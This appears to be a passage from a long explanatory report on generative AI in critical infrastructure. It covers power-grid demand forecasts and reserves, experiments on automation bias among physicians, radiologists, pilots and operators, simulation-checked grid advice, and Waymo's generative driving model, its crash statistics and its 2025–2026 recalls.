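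| Revised schedule, hours ahead | The shortage becomes visible | Measured temperature and demand, while fast-starting stations are still available |
| Economic dispatch, every few minutes | Stations run harder than planned | Measured demand, which now matters more than the original forecast |
| Automatic control, every few seconds | The grid's frequency starts to fall | Reserves in running stations |
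| Emergency protection | Too little power remains | Relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid |

A power station's own controllers operate its valves using measured speed, temperature and pressure, and its trips work even if the forecast is wrong. This is the main argument for limiting generative models to forecasting. Its weakness is that a bad forecast can leave the later stages without the resources they need. Once demand is rising, dispatch can call only on stations that are running or can start quickly. Similarly, the water tank's level controller cannot meet a peak if the scheduler has let the tank run low beforehand.

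People also remain in charge of the schedule. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the American grid operator PJM, lists better forecasting among the uses of AI but adds, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

### A forecast that is 5% too low

Suppose the power company from the earlier example forecasts a peak of 3,800 MW and demand reaches 4,000 MW, so the forecast is 5% too low. At Santee Cooper's rate of 100 MW per degree, a temperature error of two degrees would cause this shortfall. The company has started stations with 4,000 MW of capacity, which is the forecast plus a reserve of 200 MW. It chose that reserve so that it could lose its largest generator, which produces 200 MW, without cutting anyone off.

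At the peak, every running station is at full output. Customers notice nothing, but the company has no reserve left. If its largest generator then fails, the company is 200 MW short and has to disconnect customers or buy emergency power, if a neighbouring utility has any to sell. At Santee Cooper's worst price, that power would cost $200,000 an hour.

An ensemble lets the company reserve capacity for forecast error as well as for a failed generator. In the table, the company plans for the demand that only five of 100 samples exceed, then adds the same 200 MW.

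| Basis of the schedule | Capacity running | Reserve left at a demand of 4,000 MW | Shortage if the largest generator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast of 3,800 MW | 4,000 MW | 0 | 200 MW |
| Well-calibrated ensemble | 4,200 MW | 200 MW | 0 |
| Ensemble with half the spread it should have | 4,100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |

On most mornings, nobody needs the extra 200 MW, but it still costs money. A utility could get the same protection by always adding 5% to its forecast. An ensemble is worth more than this fixed margin only if its spread is wider on uncertain mornings and narrower on predictable ones, so that the utility holds less reserve on average for the same risk. To show the value of a generative forecast, a utility should compare it with a fixed margin.

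### Extreme weather and shared errors

Grid operators most need good forecasts in extreme weather, but models have few past examples of it to learn from. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that both of ECMWF's ensembles, one generative and one physics-based, gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rain, the generative one by more. A likely reason is its coarser resolution, with grid points about 30 kilometres apart instead of 9. Two weeks later, in a French heatwave, the generative ensemble predicted temperatures more accurately than the physics-based one from about a week ahead. Two events are too few to show which kind of model handles extremes better.

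A small ensemble can also miss rare events by chance. If an outcome has a probability of one in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of 51 members will include it. Models that need little computation per sample can reduce this problem by drawing thousands. But if a model has learned to underestimate heavy rain, the extra samples will have the same error.

Generative weather models can also produce forecasts that make little physical sense. Beyond the seventh day, AIFS ENS sometimes forecast unrealistic cold at high altitudes and in certain regions, including the Red Sea. These errors resemble hallucinations, and forecasters can catch them fairly easily because they know roughly how cold those places get. A three-degree error on a winter morning in South Carolina would be harder to catch because it would look plausible.

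Forecast errors are more serious when many companies share them. Santee Cooper and NextEra both plan to use WeatherNext 2. If it predicted a mild morning across the southeastern United States and temperatures fell below freezing, both could run short of power at once, while each might be counting on buying it from neighbours. Utilities that rely on the same physics-based forecast already face this risk. It would grow if one generative model became so much better than its rivals that everybody adopted it, which the hurricane results suggest could happen.

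A second forecast is a useful check only to the extent that it is independent of the first. According to ECMWF, the current version of AIFS ENS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system. If that system's estimate of the current temperature over the Atlantic were wrong, both forecasts would start with the same error. Comparing them is still useful because they can differ about what happens next, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

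ECMWF also found that the first version of AIFS ENS, its generative model, made worse forecasts when started from data produced by a new version of the physics system. ECMWF therefore retrained the model on the new data and upgraded both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026. A utility that had sized its reserves from the old ensemble's errors would have had to check those reserves again, even if its own software had not changed.

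### A forecast that nobody checked

The ISA briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a fictional incident in which a wrong forecast causes a local power cut. An operator called Jim sets the maximum load for an electric car charging station. He accepts the limit his AI assistant recommends based on a day-ahead forecast. The chargers then draw more power than the feeder can supply, and the feeder disconnects from the grid. Jim lowers the charging load by hand while a colleague reconfigures the network to restore supply.

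For example, suppose the feeder can carry 10 MW and its other customers are forecast to use 6 MW, so Jim allows the chargers 4 MW. If the other customers then use 8 MW, the total reaches 12 MW.

The forecast came from support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning that isn't generative. Running it again would have produced the same 6 MW and might have made Jim more confident. A generative model might have helped by producing samples between 5 and 8 MW, which would have shown Jim that 4 MW was too much for the chargers. If all its samples had been near 6 MW, it would have been no better than the original forecast.

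The suppliers' criteria wouldn't have prevented the incident. They allow non-generative machine learning to act by itself at every level of criticality, and *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that Jim's assistant could have set the limit without him. The fictional investigators recommend connecting the charging software to the grid monitoring system, adding software checks, and regularly reading live data. With a live reading of the feeder's load, the software could have reduced charging as the total approached 10 MW, whatever kind of model had made the forecast.

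An invented story can't show how often such failures happen, and utilities may have trouble finding out from their own records. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, Wilden (2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. To investigate a shortage, a utility would need the forecast as it stood when staff chose which power stations to run, along with the model version, the starting data and any changes people made. It would also need the same records from ordinary days, because a forecast that was 5% too low on a day when no generator failed would otherwise go unrecorded.

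## Experiments on people who act on AI advice

Most of the guidance lets a generative model give advice as long as a person makes the decision. The suppliers' command broker rule works only if that person notices when the advice is wrong. Since 2025, researchers have tested this with language models, mostly in medicine, by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. In the largest of these experiments, radiologists followed between 25% and 80% of a model's wrong diagnoses, depending on how the model presented them.

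### How automation can weaken its supervisor

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as opening the water tank's inlet when the gauge shows a nearly full tank. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Checking every recommendation prevents only errors of commission, because in an error of omission there is no recommendation to check.

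Operators can also lose situation awareness, an accurate picture of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. When the model stops responding, an operator who has approved 40 set-point changes without working any of them out may not know why the water level is where it is. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand also get worse at it, though more slowly, which matters if manual control is the fallback.

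In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. Human supervision is therefore least dependable in a busy emergency.

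Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

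### Physicians with a language model

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Half received the original recommendations, and half received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed version.

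The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed version. Half of the flawed group's advice was still correct. If both groups did equally well on those cases, accuracy fell by about 29 percentage points on the cases where the advice was wrong. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Both groups had access to advice, so the trial didn't measure how well the physicians would have done alone.

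In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and a short description. One group worked without a language model, and the rest received GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
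|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (may be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (may be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's errors is therefore supported only by the comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better partly because they followed correct advice more often and because GPT-4 was right more often when it gave its reasoning.

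The high figure for the list of five also needs caution because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and these were not always the same cases across formats. "Following" meant giving the same diagnosis as GPT-4, so it includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. Still, Spitzer and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arose because a list of five can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else.

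People also reject good advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. In both experiments, human review made the final answers worse on average than the model's own. These results don't justify removing operators from a control room, because a written case contains the facts needed for a diagnosis, while a plant's sensors may not capture a fact needed for the decision.

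Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians weren't simply copying. However, the comparison doesn't show what physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

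### Pilots, air traffic controllers and people at monitors

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) put 23 pilots in a flight simulator and recreated the conditions of real accidents at a mountain airport. Eleven pilots could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to the aircraft's manuals. The others had LISA, a program that compared the aircraft's state with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

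In one scenario the engine was losing power, and the right decision was not to take off. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the other scenario the aircraft was working properly but could barely climb in the heat. Every pilot with LISA cleared the mountains, compared with four of the 11 with the language model.

Nine of those 11 had stopped using the language model by then. The other two asked it about the wing flaps, and it gave them a setting that suits most training aircraft but not this one. Both followed the advice and crashed. Five of the nine who didn't ask also crashed, so the advice can't explain all of the difference, and two pilots are too few to estimate how often people accept wrong advice. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of using generative rather than conventional software, because LISA read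 the instruments and gave advice unprompted, while the language model answered only when asked.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language model that adjusted its guidance to pilots' mental workload in a virtual cockpit. The pilots finished their preflight tasks faster with it than with a paper checklist, though the group was small.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic exchanges with pilots. The models scored about 4.1 out of 5 for conciseness and for handling callsigns, but 2.1 for operational correctness. No controllers acted on the models' advice, so the study doesn't show how many errors controllers would have caught. But the gap between the scores is worrying because a wrong instruction is harder to notice when it is phrased correctly.

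Most research on industrial control rooms has used kinds of AI other than generative AI. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* describes a simulated control room in which an AI system recommended actions when the process went wrong. Operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness could fall as they came to depend on the recommendations.

An experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses also resembled control-room work, because participants watched patients' vital signs remotely and rated how worried they were. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60% compared with no AI help, while the most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%. The AI system was not a language model. It showed its prediction as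 a solid red bar, and notes pointing out relevant data made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction.

The researchers write in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that the nurses didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that lack of effort wasn't the cause. This is a problem for CISA's advice to train operators to check AI output against other sources, because operators may still interpret those sources in light of the prediction.

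### How much carries over to a control room

No published experiment appears to have given licensed plant or grid operators both correct and deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The medical results are therefore the best available guide, but operators could do better or worse.

Operators could be better at judging AI advice than the people in many experiments, because operators are experts doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with stronger effects used online workers who had little reason to check the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and American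 military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Operators can also check the result of following a recommendation. If the level in the water tank keeps rising, they usually have time to reverse the action, whereas a radiologist may not learn about a wrong diagnosis for months. But this helps only if the instruments work. If the level sensor is stuck, the model's advice and the operator's display will both be based on the same wrong reading.

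Other differences make the medical figures look optimistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases, which don't change while the physician thinks. In the Pakistani trial, the group with flawed advice also received wrong recommendations in half of its cases, far more than would be acceptable in a plant. An operator who sees only one wrong recommendation in 50 has more reason to stop checking.

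Testing how often operators catch rare AI errors would take a lot of simulator time. If 2% of recommendations were wrong, researchers would need about 2,500 recommendations to observe 50 wrong ones. If operators caught 35 of those 50, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The experiments so far ended too soon to measure any loss of manual skill.

### Simulating advice before the operator sees it

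Grid operators have good reasons to want help. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, note that the North American reliability standards alone run to 1,926 pages. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. Both works come from the US energy laboratory NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which is developing a language-model assistant called eGridGPT.

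In the planned workflow, an operator asks a question, such as how to relieve an overloaded line. The language model combines the question with live grid data and drafts possible actions, which the operator can't see yet. A digital twin, a simulation of the grid updated with live data, then calculates the effects of each action and passes on only the workable ones. The operator can add complications, such as a communications failure, and the system runs the simulations again. It removes any action that could cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest.

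Testing each recommendation in a simulation could catch many hallucinations. If the model recommended switching off a line that two cities depended on, the simulation would show the resulting overload. The test wouldn't catch an error in the data that the model and the simulation share. It might also make operators less careful, because they would know that every recommendation had already passed a test.

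Choi and colleagues report test results for a much easier task. Planning engineers and control-room staff often use different names for the same equipment, and regional staff usually need weeks to match them. A small language model matched the names within a minute, and a simulation based on its matches closely reproduced the behaviour of the control room's own model. This could save a lot of work, but the results aren't evidence about advice to operators.

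Kroposki's slides, posted in December 2025, also present an alarm assistant that proposes steps such as rerunning a calculation or changing generators' output, each with a yes-or-no prompt. Such prompts save time but make approval the easiest response. Kroposki lists full automation of eGridGPT and its digital twin as a next step and envisages more automation in emergencies, when human checks are weakest but delay does the most harm.

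Other tools leave more of the work to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines within the next 24 hours. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a design that shows the operator the predicted effect of an action and the AI's confidence in it. The operator can also ask for an explanation or simulate an alternative. The radiology experiment is a reason to test whether a list of plans discourages operators from thinking of others.

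### When advice reduces errors

Suppose a model's advice is wrong 2% of the time and the operator catches 70% of the errors. The operator then follows wrong advice in 0.6% of decisions:

0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.006

Radiologists caught close to 70% of the wrong diagnoses with two of the three formats, but as few as 20% with the list of five. A 20% catch rate would leave 1.6% of decisions wrong.

Whether 0.6% is good depends on how often the operator would be wrong without advice. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the operator catches, and *u* is the unaided error rate, then advice helps when:

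*w* × (1 − *c*) < *u*

| Unaided errors per 1,000 decisions | Share of wrong advice the operator must catch |
|---|---|
| 30 | Any share, even none |
| 10 | More than 50% |
| 6 | More than 70% |
| 2 | More than 90% |

The same tool could therefore help a trainee but make an expert perform worse. A plant would have to measure how often its operators make mistakes without the tool, for example in a training simulator, before it could tell whether the advice helped.

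The formula assumes that operators accept all correct advice and choose correctly whenever they reject wrong advice. Suppose instead that they reject 5% of correct advice, and that one in ten of their own choices is wrong when they reject advice. This adds 0.49 percentage points from rejected correct advice and 0.14 from rejected wrong advice. The total error rate rises from 0.6% to 1.23%, which is worse than an unaided rate of 1%.

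AI advice can also lower an operator's average error rate while causing more errors in the most difficult situations. Suppose an operator without advice makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions, five of them in the 20 situations where the model is wrong. With advice, the operator makes six errors in those 20 situations and none elsewhere. Total errors fall from ten to six, but if those 20 situations are the emergencies, the plant could become less safe.

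A simulation like eGridGPT's could reduce errors even if it made operators careless. If it removed 90% of the wrong advice, the share of wrong recommendations reaching the operator would fall from 2% to 0.2%. An operator who accepted every recommendation would then still make fewer errors than one who caught 70% of the errors in unchecked advice. However, the 90% is an assumption, and nobody has shown that a grid simulation catches that share of a language model's mistakes.

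### Remedies that researchers have tested

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to show physicians how far to trust each AI recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained to use AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

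This is the best evidence for any remedy with a language model, but the remedy combines a display of uncertainty with a separate check, so we can't tell which of them helped. A traffic light could also show green beside wrong advice, because different language models often make the same mistakes. That might be worse than showing no light, since the nursing experiment suggests that people follow the most prominent signal on the screen.

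A general warning that the AI can be wrong is less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of image. They made errors on 35% of those images without the warning and 32% with it, while people without AI made errors on 4%. In a later phase, the error rates on the same type of image were 24% for people who had not been warned, 15% for those who had, and 6% for people who had never had AI help. The warning therefore did more to limit what people learned from the AI's mistakes than to stop them from following its advice.

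Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. It doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first made their own estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a wrong judgement to a right one 29 times and a right judgement to a wrong one 38 times. Every pathologist estimated first, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the AI's estimate first.

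Deciding first has a drawback too. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them early, but made little difference once the physicians had formed their own view. Deciding first also wouldn't have helped the two pilots if they already believed the flaps should be slightly extended, as most pilots in the study did, because the language model's advice would only have confirmed their mistaken belief.

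Explanations of AI advice have mixed results and can increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For the water tank, "open the inlet because the level is 2.5 metres and falling" is a useful explanation if the operator can read the level from a separate gauge. A page of plausible reasoning about future demand would take much longer to check.

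More time may make people's errors smaller without making them accept wrong advice less often. The pathologists changed correct judgements to wrong ones in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry. An operator with half an hour to decide can at least look at other instruments and ask a colleague. When the plant could leave its safe range within seconds, an automatic safety filter has to do the checking.

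## The record of generative models that drive cars

Driverless taxis need automatic checks of this kind because nobody on board can step in within a second. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless fleet in which a generative model proposes the actions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on similar streets. In November 2026, Waymo withdrew its cars from American freeways because they kept entering closed lanes.

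### From sensors to a trajectory

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the model that drives the company's cars. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The encoder produces a list of nearby objects and learned numerical descriptions of the scene. A vision-language model (VLM) interprets images using general knowledge from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Both feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, calls the decoder "generative" and lists driving actions among its outputs.

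Waymo's VLM gives the rest of the driving system hints about unusual scenes but doesn't steer the car. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explained that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. This division of work resembles the one Du and Chan recommend for industrial plants, except that Waymo's fast controller is also a learned model.

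The full models are too big to run in a car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, and installs the students in its cars. A separate onboard validation layer checks each trajectory the student generates. In the terms used for the water tank, the decoder commands the actuator and the validation layer is a safety filter.

Human staff have a smaller role. A car in a confusing situation can request more information from a remote worker, who advises while the car's software makes the decision. This is the reverse of the suppliers' command broker rule.

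Waymo also uses the same foundation model to build its simulator and its "critic", a program that reviews drives and flags bad behaviour. Waymo argues that without a critic, the driving software would be judging its own performance. But a critic built from the same model may have the same gaps. If the foundation model had never learned to recognise a certain kind of roadworks sign, the car could miss it, the simulator could leave it out and the critic could rate the drive as normal. Waymo's engineers review the hardest cases themselves, and crashes and police citations provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

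### A checker that contains AI

The usual argument for a Simplex-style monitor is that it is simple enough for engineers to verify. In its August 2026 account, Waymo describes the validation layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system". It checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Waymo also calls it a "hard backstop". A learned backstop may work very well, but its AI components need the same kind of evidence as the driver it checks.

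Waymo has good reason to put AI in the checker, because traffic laws are harder to check than stopping distances. A car travelling at 40 mph and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop, so a program could use simple arithmetic to reject any trajectory that leaves less than that before an obstacle. An engineer could prove that the program always applies this rule. But to enforce the rule about stopping for school buses, the checker has to recognise the bus, its flashing lights and its stop arm, and nobody knows how to do that reliably with a few lines of ordinary code.

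Waymo's description of the layer fits two designs, or a mixture of them. In one, learned components interpret the scene and a fixed rule gives the verdict. Engineers could verify the rule, but a missed object would still lead to a wrong verdict. In the other, a learned model gives the verdict itself, and only testing could show how often it is wrong.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the world decoder, the same component that generates the trajectories. If the layer relied only on those signals, a single failure to detect a barrier could both produce a dangerous trajectory and cause the check to pass it. The overfill protection on the petrol vapour unit had a similar weakness.

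Neither account explains how Waymo verifies the layer, whether the layer interprets the sensor data separately, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection. A reader of these accounts therefore has to judge the layer by the record of the whole car.

### The crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes and compares them with police records of human driving in the same areas. The table gives the results through June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated with the Poisson method, a standard method for rare events that Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

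| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The reductions are too large to be due to chance, so any serious objection has to be about the comparison. Waymo's human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

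The injury benchmark also includes an estimate of crashes missing from police records, which a national study put at about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure has no such correction, but it depends on police reports that Waymo sometimes can't get in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction in those crashes from 95% to 91%.

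Human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drive old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that found Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo's advantage would be smaller in a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

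Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so they contain fewer people to injure. The effect is probably modest, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Peer-reviewed studies with fewer miles reached similar conclusions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues later extended that comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

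An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found a smaller benefit over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. These results are consistent with Waymo's figures because many reportable crashes injure nobody. Waymo's own data, which run to mid-2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

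That study is weaker evidence about the current generative model than its size suggests. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation*, from October 2024, presents the foundation model as the company's next generation of AI, and most of the miles in the institute's study were driven before then. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases into one total, because dividing them by release would make the results less precise.

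This argument was stronger when Waymo had fewer miles. The cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so they added about 100 million in the next six months. At Waymo's overall crash rate, those miles would include about 67 injury crashes, compared with roughly 380 at the human rate. Waymo could use them to estimate the recent reduction in injury crashes to within about five percentage points, and an assessor would learn much more about the present software.

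Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. In the 271.3 million miles, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The data don't separate crashes in which Waymo's car hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit it, but a cautious car that brakes or stops unexpectedly may well be hit from behind more often.

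### What 200 million miles can show

Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates would have about 750 injury crashes and 43 serious ones in 200 million miles. If Waymo's cars had half as many, the difference would be obvious in both categories. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on all American roads, including freeways and rural roads. At that rate, there would be two or three deaths in 200 million miles.

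A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 9% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. If a fleet did so, the 95% upper bound on its death rate, by the 3/*t* rule, would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

A fleet would need to drive about a billion miles to show that it halves deaths. Human drivers would cause about 12 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with half their rate about six. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still cause six or fewer by chance about 5% of the time. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach a billion miles in under four years, though its software would change many times by then.

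Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and acknowledges that it has too few miles to do so. Its three serious crashes could include deaths. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, because the study started from human crashes.

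### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, treats dangerous driving software as a defect. Waymo owns its cars, so in a recall it usually updates their software or restricts where they drive. Its recalls show failures that don't appear in crash statistics, because most of these failures injured nobody.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Apparent source of the fault |
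|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | A new prediction method set off an older rule |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going | The response, since the detection worked |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into construction zones at speed | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
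| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and continued | Not yet clear |
| Traffic officers, November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped when an officer was directing traffic | Not yet clear |

An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered collisions with gates and chains across roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists no injuries and no cause.

The school-bus failure is the best documented. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The new predictions sometimes indicated that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the bus. The car then moved to get out of the way and illegally passed the bus.

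Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations but hit nobody. The fault came from how a prediction and a rule worked together, so testing either one alone could have missed it. The fault arose even though the rule hadn't changed in the release, which shows why assessors hesitate to apply an old record to new software.

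The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Either the update was incomplete or the cars had a second fault with the same effect.

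The flooding recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross. The car slowed down but still drove in, so better sensors would not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, which was to stop driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo applied it the same day by changing the cars' maps and weather restrictions.

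### Closed lanes

The freeway failures lasted longer. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to the cars prioritising other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped using freeways, improved how the cars recognise construction zones and prioritise hazards, and made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It returned to freeways on 25 June.

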